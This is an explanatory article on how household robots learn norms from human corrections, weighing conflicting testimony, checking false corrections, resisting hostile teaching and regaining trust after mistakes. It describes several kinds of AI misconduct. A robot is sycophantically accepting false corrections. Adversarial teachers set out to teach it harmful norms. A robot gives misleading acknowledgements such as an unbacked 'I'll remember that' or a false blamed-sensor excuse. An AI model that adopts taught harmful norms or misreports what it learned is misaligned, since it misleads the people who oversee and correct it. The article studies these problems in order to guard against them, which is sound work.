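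The respondents chose to take part, and they answered both versions of each question, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. The poll also asked about an order that harmed mainly the person giving it. Respondents might give much less weight to who owns the robot if Emma told it to throw away her neighbour's wine.

Children's expectations of a robot depend on its role. In *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) held 75-minute design sessions with 17 children aged 6 to 9. The children gave autonomy to robots presented as teachers, expected classmate robots to behave as equals and expected robots they were mentoring to defer to them. They especially resisted robots' control over matters that adults normally regulate and over areas tied to the children's own skills or self-expression. They also saw robots as less legitimate authorities than humans.

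A robot that learns household norms from corrections looks much as if children were mentoring it, so a child may expect it to obey, which parents may not want. *Why robots need to be able to say no*, in The Conversation, gives the example of a preschooler who orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. The robot could refuse and still learn from the same child that a particular teddy bear must never go in the wash.

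One approach to bystanders is to let the robot's main user decide how it responds to them. *COMMET* (2025) treats another person's attempt to command a busy robot as a conflict. A language model uses five earlier cases, including pictures and the urgency of each conflict, to predict which response the user would prefer. This could work well for interruptions but is less suitable for norms, because the other person may be Casey, and the user's preferences don't settle what happens to Casey's mug.

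A robot's refusal can also change what people do. In experiments by Briggs and colleagues, people told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, including one they had just watched it finish building. The robot protested when they ordered it to knock down that tower, and nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent it to one of those first. The robot would have obeyed once it had used up its protests, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before then. A housemate who believes that the mug is theirs may be more persistent than these participants, who were disagreeing with the robot over cans.

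### When two people with standing disagree

Some corrections only seem to conflict because people have different situations in mind. Casey may want the mug left alone at breakfast but not mind what happens to it in the evening, so the robot should check whether two people are talking about the same situation before it concludes that they disagree. The robot needs a different method when a person makes an exception to their own earlier rule, since that isn't a disagreement between people.

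If the disagreement is real, the robot has to combine two statements and track how unsure it still is. Ordinary probabilities make this awkward. If the robot gives a probability of 0.7 to "taking the mug is forbidden", it must give 0.3 to "taking the mug is allowed", even if nobody has said that it is allowed. A *belief function* can assign the 0.3 to "don't know" instead.

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) uses belief functions to give each norm a range. The lower end is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. A range from 0 to 1 means there is no evidence either way, while a narrow range around 0.5 means there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts. Each source of evidence, such as a person, a sign or an observed action, also has a weight for its reliability.

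They tested this on judgements from an experiment in which 360 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and said whether various actions were appropriate there. One simulated learner gave a range of 0.27 to 0.64 for talking in a library, which 42% of respondents had called appropriate. It had no data on using computers in a boardroom, so that range correctly stayed at 0 to 1. A second learner was unsure which room it was in as it moved from the library to the boardroom. Its range for talking in the library was 0.57 to 0.78, which is too high, because it had counted some of the boardroom judgements as evidence about the library. The researchers gave all respondents equal weight, so they didn't test how well the method handles unreliable teachers.

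Sarathy and colleagues update each range with a weighted average of the old evidence and the new. A more common method, which Olson and Forbus's 2021 program used, is Dempster's rule. It multiplies the weights. Suppose Casey's statement gives 0.7 to "forbidden" and leaves 0.3 on "don't know", while Blake's gives 0.6 to "allowed" and leaves 0.4 on "don't know":

| | Blake: allowed (0.6) | Blake: don't know (0.4) |
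|---|---|---|
| **Casey: forbidden (0.7)** | 0.42, contradiction | 0.28, forbidden |
| **Casey: don't know (0.3)** | 0.18, allowed | 0.12, don't know |

The rule discards the 0.42 and divides the other three numbers by the remaining 0.58. This gives 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48 for "forbidden", 0.31 for "allowed" and 0.21 for undecided.

The undecided share is now smaller than in either person's statement, even though the two people contradict each other. A robot that used only the final figures could mistake this drop for learning. It should also keep the discarded 0.42, because a large contradiction is a good reason to ask Casey and Blake to resolve it.

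Olson and Forbus (2024), in *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, adapt the rule for learning what a group of people believes. The weight on each statement depends on how likely the speaker is to be sincere. In their example, Mary tells a visitor to an island, while in a library, that nobody has to wear shoes in public. Later a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor gives Mary's statement a weight of 0.9 but the barista's only 0.3, because he may not have meant what he said.

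Dempster's rule then gives 0.86 to "shoes aren't required" and 0.04 to "shoes are required", and leaves 0.10 undecided. Under the theory, as in the 2021 program, a norm is accepted if the midpoint of its range is at least 0.9. Here the range is 0.86 to 0.96, with a midpoint of 0.91, so the visitor can conclude that shoes aren't required. For Casey and Blake, the range for "forbidden" is 0.48 to 0.69, so the robot would accept neither view.

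Olson and Forbus make two changes to Dempster's rule:

- *The learner always keeps some doubt.* If it gave Mary's statement a weight of 1, the barista's would have no effect at all. The learner therefore leaves some weight on "don't know" for every speaker, with a default of 0.1, so that nobody can completely override anyone else.
- *The learner never counts the same statement twice.* Thinking about Mary's remark again shouldn't make the visitor more certain, so the learner records which statements it has already combined.

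The second change doesn't stop a person from repeating themselves on different occasions. Under Dempster's rule, if Blake said "you can take it" on three mornings and the robot treated each remark as new evidence, the weight on "allowed" would rise from 0.31 to 0.81, and the weight on Casey's single objection would fall to 0.13. To prevent one speaker from flooding the learner with evidence, Olson and Forbus suggest counting only each person's latest statement.

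It's also unclear where a robot would get the weights. Olson and Forbus propose that a listener ask itself how often, in the speaker's position, it would say what it really believed. They admit that a machine doesn't start with this kind of self-knowledge. Even a perfect estimate of sincerity wouldn't measure standing, since a visitor can sincerely believe that Casey's mug should go in the bin.

The rule against letting one speaker override the others is sensible for learning what islanders think about shoes, but it's wrong for a mug that belongs only to Casey, because the rest of the household can't outvote the owner. Olson and Forbus intend their theory for predicting what people believe. They say it shouldn't guide an AI system's actions without explicit moral safeguards. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) therefore treats three problems separately: learning what one person believes,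 learning what a population believes, and deciding which of those norms to adopt.

A household robot could therefore check who has the right to decide before it combines people's views. If only Casey may decide about the mug, the robot should leave Blake's view out. If they own it jointly, no formula can decide for them, and the robot should leave the mug where it is while they talk. The *LUDIUS* benchmark takes a similar approach to conflicting requests, requiring the robot to handle them without simply carrying out one side's wishes. In one episode, a resident has asked for scissors, and another picks up the only pair just before the robot can. The robot is expected to tell the second resident that someone else has asked for them.

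### When an honest teacher is wrong

People entitled to correct a robot still make mistakes. One example in The Conversation is a forgetful owner who tells a care robot to wash "dirty clothes" that have just come out of the washing machine. The robot may be able to check for such mistakes.

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents GAVA, a system that treats a person's factual correction as a hypothesis. GAVA can accept the correction, reject it, check it by looking, or ask the speaker. The paper connects the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false statements. A sycophantic robot would act on those statements as well as agree with them.

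GAVA compares the expected loss from each of these four responses, as in the calculation about whether to ask before taking Casey's mug, and picks the response with the lowest expected loss.

In one example, a simulated robot needs a saltshaker, and the user says that it is in cabinet 2. The robot does not know whether this is true, so it gives the correction a probability of 0.5. Accepting a false correction and rejecting a true one each carry a penalty of 1, so either choice has an expected penalty of 0.5. Asking carries a penalty of 0.25 and looking carries a penalty of 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction.

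The researchers tested GAVA in text-only household tasks. They picked 162 early moments and wrote a true and a false correction for each, in three wordings, for a total of 972 corrections. A robot that always accepted corrections was right 50% of the time, because half the corrections were false. GAVA and a robot that always checked were both right every time, but their perfect scores are less impressive because the simulation gave a complete and accurate list of each cabinet's contents.

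A later version also used what it had learned from training games about where objects usually are, so it could skip some checks. The table compares this version with a robot that always checked. Each action counts as 1, and each question adds a penalty.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 340 | 308 |
| Wrong decisions by GAVA | 4 | 4 |
| Average saving compared with always checking | 0.56 | 0.66 |

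In the second test, a robot that relied only on its knowledge of where things usually are made 32 wrong decisions. Background knowledge is therefore more useful for deciding when to check than as a replacement for checking. It is still unclear whether looking is better than asking the speaker. GAVA had a slightly lower total cost than a version that could ask but not look, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an advantage. Every method also completed every task, so accepting a false correction caused some delay but never made a task fail.

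No people took part, all the corrections were about where something was, and nobody was trying to deceive the robot. A norm is harder to check than a location. A robot can open a cabinet to find a saltshaker, but it can't see whether Casey minds sharing a mug. It can sometimes check the facts behind a norm, for example by reading a name on the mug or remembering who usually drinks from it.

The same reasoning would have helped the Baxter. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the second user owns the object. Let the loss be 10 for throwing away somebody else's property, 1 for wrongly refusing and 0.25 for asking the first user. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 for obeying and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for refusing. Both are higher than 0.25, so the robot should ask. With these invented values, it shouldn't throw the object away without asking until it is at least 97.5% sure. The calculation assumes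 that the first user is available and truthful. If not, the robot can put the object aside.

### When the teacher means harm

People can also trick language-model robots into doing things they should refuse to do. Checking facts helps only if the lie is about a fact. Someone could instead try to teach a robot bad norms, and a robot that learns all its norms from people has no other norms by which to judge the bad ones.

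*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) gives a norm-learning program five principles that no teacher can change. Four forbid harming others, hindering their freedom, treating them unfairly and hindering their access to resources. The fifth requires helping others. The program applies a principle to a new case by looking for a connection between the two in its general knowledge. For instance, kicking a dog harms a living being, so the program concludes that it is forbidden, however many people say it's good. If the program finds no connection to any principle, it treats the matter as a convention and accepts what people tell it.

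To test this, the researchers collected 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and reversed the judgements. In this "Inverted World", hitting people, talking back to a teacher and eating with one's fingers are all required. They trained the program on the reversed judgements, with and without the five principles, and then asked it about the 109 distinct cases:

| | With fixed principles | Without them |
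|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly despite the teaching | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| — based on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| — based on the requirement to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions learned as taught | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

So the program could learn strange table manners without learning that it should hit people. The only convention it did not learn was talking back to a teacher, because it had linked that to harm.

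The requirement to help worked badly because it doesn't specify which kind of help to give, or when, so the program couldn't infer "you must share" from "you must help". A ban on harm, by contrast, covers every particular way of harming someone. A robot protected in this way might refuse to hurt an injured person but still let somebody talk it out of helping that person.

The test also favoured the principles. Olson and Forbus chose the five principles themselves, and where the original studies conflicted on whether a case was moral or conventional, they relabelled it to agree with their principles. They also added some missing concepts to the program's general knowledge by hand. The results are good evidence that fixed prohibitions can withstand hostile teaching, but they don't show that these are the right prohibitions or that the line between morality and convention is in the right place.

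Olson and Forbus hold that some acts are wrong whatever a society thinks, and that a society's moral beliefs can therefore be mistaken. Many people would agree that hitting is wrong, but "unfairness" and "freedom" leave much more room for argument, and whoever builds the robot would settle those arguments for every household that buys one. Briggs and colleagues point out that cultures differ both in their norms and in how much weight they give to each. Even an agreed principle needs interpretation, since a surgeon has to cut a patient to help. Olson and Forbus regard such contradictions as useful because they reveal real dilemmas, but the robot still has to choose how to act when it meets one.

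A robot could classify taking Casey's mug in either way. If it treats the act as hindering Casey's access to resources, no teacher can persuade it that taking the mug is fine, and it will need some way to recognise when Casey has agreed. If it treats the rule against taking the mug as a household convention, a teacher can change the rule, so protecting the mug depends on how well the robot judges whom to believe.

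## Do people trust a robot more when they see it learn from a correction?

People who correct a robot also have to judge whether to believe it afterwards. If the robot puts Casey's mug down and says, "Sorry, I'll remember that," a housemate who believes it may go to work and leave it to clear the table alone. Someone who doubts it will stay and watch, or hide the mug in a cupboard. Experiments suggest that people trust a robot more as it improves, and that teaching it themselves may add to their trust, although one experiment found no benefit from teaching. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether seeing a robot learn a norm makes people trust it more.

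### Competence, morals and reliance

Housemates might doubt the robot's competence, such as whether it can tell one mug from another, or its morals, such as whether it respects other people's belongings. A questionnaire by Ullman and Malle measures these two kinds of trust separately. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, used a version in which people rate how well various words describe the robot. "Skilled" and "dependable" count towards trust in its performance, while "principled", "sincere" and "considerate" count towards moral trust.

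When a robot breaks a norm that somebody has already taught it, people can't easily tell why. If it takes Casey's mug again the day after a correction, it may have forgotten the rule, or it may have put tidying the table ahead of the rule. The difference matters because people judge the two failures differently. Research that Nagy reviews on trust between people found that they treat one dishonest act as proof of bad character, but don't treat one poor performance as proof of incompetence.

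Trust ratings also differ from reliance, which is what people let the robot do. Someone could rate their trust in the robot 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire and still put the mug in the cupboard themselves rather than let the robot do it.

### Teaching a robot or watching it learn

In a 2023 experiment by Chi and Malle, 220 people taught a robot over 15 trials and adjusted their trust in it to its progress from one trial to the next. People evidently notice whether a robot is learning. But every participant taught the robot, so the experiment couldn't show whether teaching itself affected their trust.

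Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested this by randomly assigning people either to teach a virtual robot or only to supervise it. As in the Brown group's other experiments, the robot was learning to behave properly in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, it went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Teachers' trust held up better through the early mistakes, and they ended up trusting the robot more than supervisors did on additional tasks. They also gave themselves more credit for its improvement. These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly.

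The researchers controlled how the robot behaved, so the teachers were probably wrong to take much of that credit. Their confidence did no harm in this experiment, because the robot had become nearly flawless. At home, someone who feels they have taught a robot well might be just as confident even if it has learned nothing.

Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, found no effect of teaching a robot on trust in it. At Bielefeld University, 143 adults met NAO, a small humanoid robot that had to learn to recognise circles, squares and triangles. One group taught it by marking its choices right or wrong, a second watched the experimenter do so, a third was told only that the robot had been trained, and a control group was told nothing about its learning. Participants rated their trust in the robot, then played a card game with it in which they had to work out the shapes and colours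 of hidden cards. The robot suggested answers, but participants were not told that it was using the wrong rule for colours.

| Average rating out of 7 | Taught the robot | Watched it learn | Heard that it had trained | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of having invested in the robot | 3.10 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Trust in its competence and reliability | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.02 | 4.24 |
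| Emotional trust | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.11 | 4.57 |
| Confidence in its answers about shapes | 5.61 | 5.57 | 5.33 | 5.91 |
| Confidence in its answers about colours | 3.93 | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4.42 |

People who taught the robot felt significantly more invested in it, but none of the differences in trust was significant. If anything, the people who knew nothing about its learning trusted it most. Those who watched somebody correct the robot and saw it improve trusted it about as much as those who had only heard that it had trained.

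The conflict with Chi and Malle may arise because anyone who sees a robot learn also sees it make mistakes. In Tarakli's experiment, only the people who taught or watched the robot saw its early errors, which may have cancelled out any benefit of seeing it improve. In the Brown experiment, teachers and supervisors both saw a robot that started out badly. The tasks also differed, since recognising a triangle has nothing to do with norms. In addition, Tarakli planned for enough participants to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

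People's confidence did vary with the quality of the robot's answers. In every group, people were more confident about its suggestions for shapes than for colours, where it was using the wrong rule. A household might come to trust a robot with the dishes but still doubt that it knows which mug belongs to whom.

In the same experiment, people's trust ratings were only weakly related to how much they relied on the robot. Tarakli recorded whether people changed their own answers to match the robot's. Trust ratings explained only 5% of the variation in how often people changed their answers for shapes, and about 1% for colours.

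### What an apology or explanation adds

A robot can acknowledge a correction before it has had a chance to behave better. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording of the acknowledgement can matter. In the study, 44 students went on two simulated military missions with a virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot. The partner was supposed to guide them around explosives, but partway through each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead.

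On one mission, the partner explained it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated its ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
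|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error almost completely restored trust in the partner's benevolence and integrity, and partly restored trust in the partner's ability. Explaining the choice also restored some trust in the partner's ability, but made the partner seem even less benevolent. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot.

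Participants gave their last ratings before they knew whether the partner's next instruction was safe, so their trust recovered without any evidence that the partner had become better at finding explosives. The study had no group without an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway, but this can't account for the different effects of the two explanations. Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting fault worked like an apology, and that people may have taken it as a sign that the partner could reflect on its mistakes and learn from them. Some participants also blamed the sensor rather than the partner.

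A household robot would probably lose less trust by saying "I didn't recognise Casey's mug" than by saying "I took it because I had to finish the table." Its designers therefore have a reason to make it always blame a weak camera. But if the robot had recognised the mug and ranked the norm too low, that excuse would hide the error the housemates need to correct.

Nagy compared more kinds of response, using a robot that kept failing. The analysis covered 217 people who played an online game with a simulated Pepper robot. In each of seven rounds, they searched a maze for coins and decided whether to keep their coins or put them towards a team score. The team score grew only if both players contributed, and people had to decide before seeing what the robot had done.

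The robot contributed for three rounds. In the last four rounds, it either found no coins (a failure of competence) or kept its coins for itself (a breach of integrity). After each failure it apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or said nothing, depending on the group.

People's trust in the robot's performance averaged 4.15 out of 7 when it offered compensation, 3.34 when it apologized and 3.26 when it gave an explanation. People were also more willing to work with the robot again after an offer of compensation than after an apology (3.95 versus 2.60). *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a later journal paper on an experiment with the same design, also reports that compensation was the most effective response.

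The "compensation" consisted of promises such as "I will perform better in the next round", but the robot then failed again. These promises also did not earn significantly more trust than silence. People who received apologies rated the robot as less honest than people who received no message did (2.77 versus 3.99). One apology said that the robot should have done better "as promised", which may have reminded people that it had broken its promise.

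None of the responses significantly changed how often people put their coins towards the team score. The test could have missed a modest effect, because it included the four decisions people made before they had seen any failure. Even so, the higher ratings that came with promises are only weak evidence that people would rely on the robot more. The type of failure clearly affected their decisions. Among people who got no message, 61% kept their coins in the last round if the robot had been selfish, compared with 22% if it had found nothing.

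Broken promises did more obvious damage in *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), an online study in which a robot repeatedly failed by saying one thing while its non-verbal behaviour conveyed another. People trusted the robot significantly less when it made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. This seems to conflict with the coin game's results, but the two studies used different failures and messages, and the coin game's apologies may have been unusually bad. A robot that has just moved Casey's mug would be safer apologising and promising only what it can deliver.

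Other experiments also suggest that what a robot says after a mistake has a limited effect on trust. In one described by the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. By the third mistake, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored its trustworthiness. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denying a mistake made people more uncomfortable than apologising or offering compensation. Esterwood and Robert had earlier written, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, that the research was so fragmented that it was largely unknown whether these strategies worked for robots. There are more experiments now, but their results on apologies still conflict.

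### Which part of a correction builds trust?

When a correction goes well, somebody teaches the robot, the robot acknowledges it, and the robot then behaves better. The experiments separate some of these factors but not all. Chi and Malle varied who taught the robot, but it improved for all participants. Kox's team and Nagy varied what the robot said, but their robots either did not improve or had no chance to show improvement before the ratings.

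In *Robots' Ability to Learn from Errors*, Buttazzoni, Drosinou and colleagues (2026) compared robots that learn with robots that don't. In their online survey, people who had interacted with a learning robot were more willing to report billing errors to shops. This finding is about people's own honesty rather than their trust in the robot.

None of these studies isolates the effect of seeing a robot update a norm. A direct test would have each participant correct a robot for taking somebody's mug. Half the robots would acknowledge the correction and half would say nothing. Within each half, some would leave the mug alone the next day and others would take it again. The researchers would then ask participants how competent and considerate the robot seemed, and see whether they would leave the robot unattended with the mug.

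Putting a second item that belongs to the mug's owner on the table would help show whether people notice when a robot has learned to spare only the mug.

Until somebody runs such a test, the best guess is that better behaviour matters most for trust, because people track a robot's progress closely and the harm from repeated failures lasts longer than the benefit of its excuses. Acknowledgement probably helps mainly between the correction and the robot's next chance to act on it.

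### When the robot forgets, or seems too human

People who teach a robot won't necessarily keep trusting it. Computer scientists have methods that help a learning system forget less, but they usually test them on prepared datasets. Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues point out in *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust* that such tests leave unclear how people will perceive a robot that learns from them over several meetings.

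In one experiment, 60 people each taught a mobile robot to recognise objects over five sessions. When the robot forgot objects it had already learned, people saw it as less trustworthy and less competent over the sessions, though they did not find it more work to teach. Early mistakes can look like part of learning, but forgetting undoes progress the teacher has already seen. A robot that leaves Casey's mug alone all week and then takes it on Saturday could therefore lose more trust than one that took a few days to learn the rule.

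A robot's manner may also change how people interpret its mistakes. *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, on the Criminal Law Library Blog, summarises an experiment that Topoglu and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in July 2026. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours talking and making decisions with a Pepper robot. For half of them, the robot made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". For the others, it gave comparable answers without moving. By design, the robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments or gave poorly reasoned advice.

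The men became less willing to accept recommendations from either version of the robot when it made errors, but they seemed to process the two versions' errors differently. The expressive robot's errors increased activity in parts of the brain involved in noticing broken expectations and working out what others intend, while the motionless robot's errors produced no comparable pattern. The researchers suggest that people may treat an expressive robot's mistake as a social offence and a motionless robot's as a malfunction.

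This doesn't establish that people punish expressive robots more. The brain measurements were exploratory, all the participants were men, and the robot lost influence after making errors whether or not it was expressive. But the idea matters for norms, because a robot that nods when somebody says "that's Casey's!" about a mug appears to have agreed to leave it alone. If the robot takes the mug again, the housemates may feel that it has broken a promise, even though it may not have stored the correction.

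### How a robot can show what it has learned

A robot's nod shows at most that it heard something. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, covers two broad ways to narrow the gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned.

Robots can communicate their learning *implicitly*, by letting the teacher see or feel how they behave as they learn. In one project, people wearing a robotic exoskeleton on their legs tried different ways of walking and could feel it adapting to their preferences. A robot's questions can also reveal what it has and hasn't learned, as with the robot that showed people several ways to carry dishes.

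Communication is *explicit* when the robot turns what it has learned into a signal designed for people. It might highlight on a screen the places it has learned to reach, make a sound, or give the teacher a signal they can feel. The robot first has to convert its internal model into something people can understand, which should be easiest if it stores its norms as sentences or logical rules.

After the correction about the mug, an explicit report could be as short as "I won't move Casey's mug. I'll still clear Casey's plate." The second sentence shows the scope of the rule, which an apology would not. If Casey minds about the plate too, the housemate can say so before the robot clears it. The robot could also point to the objects it now treats as off limits, which would show whether it had confused Casey's mug with the identical one beside it.

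Habibian and colleagues conclude that developing a robot's learning and communication together can improve people's teaching and increase their trust. Greater trust is good only if it is warranted, so designers also need to know whether people have understood what the robot learned. The survey describes measuring this understanding as an open problem. For a household norm, designers could simply ask the housemate what the robot will do with Casey's plate tomorrow, then check the prediction. If the housemate trusts the robot but predicts wrongly, they have been reassured without learning much about it.

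### How much is "I'll remember that" worth?

A robot that speaks using a language model can easily say "I'll remember that" even if it has no memory beyond the current task. If it says this after every correction, regardless of whether it stored anything, people can't tell from the words if it did.

Suppose a housemate thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot stores corrections. Hearing it say "I'll remember that" shouldn't change this estimate if the robot would say so whether or not it stores them. The robot's behavior the next morning is much better evidence. Suppose a robot that stored the rule would leave the mug alone on 95% of mornings, and one that stored nothing would do so on 50%, because it sometimes stops before it gets to the mug. If the mug is still on the table after one morning, the chance that the robot stored the rule rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. After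 three such mornings, it is about 87%. But if the robot takes the mug on the first morning, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%.

The housemate should therefore gain confidence in the robot slowly and lose it quickly. The experiments with admissions of error and offers of compensation suggest that words alone can raise people's ratings sooner than that. The housemate may then stop watching after the robot says "I'll remember that", leaving nobody to correct it when it reaches for the mug again.

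Designers could make the sentence informative by allowing the robot to say it only after it has saved a rule and read it back from memory. It could then say, "I've saved this rule: don't move Casey's blue mug." Even that would show only that the robot had stored the rule. Language-model agents often fail to follow rules in their input, so the robot still shouldn't add, "It won't happen again."
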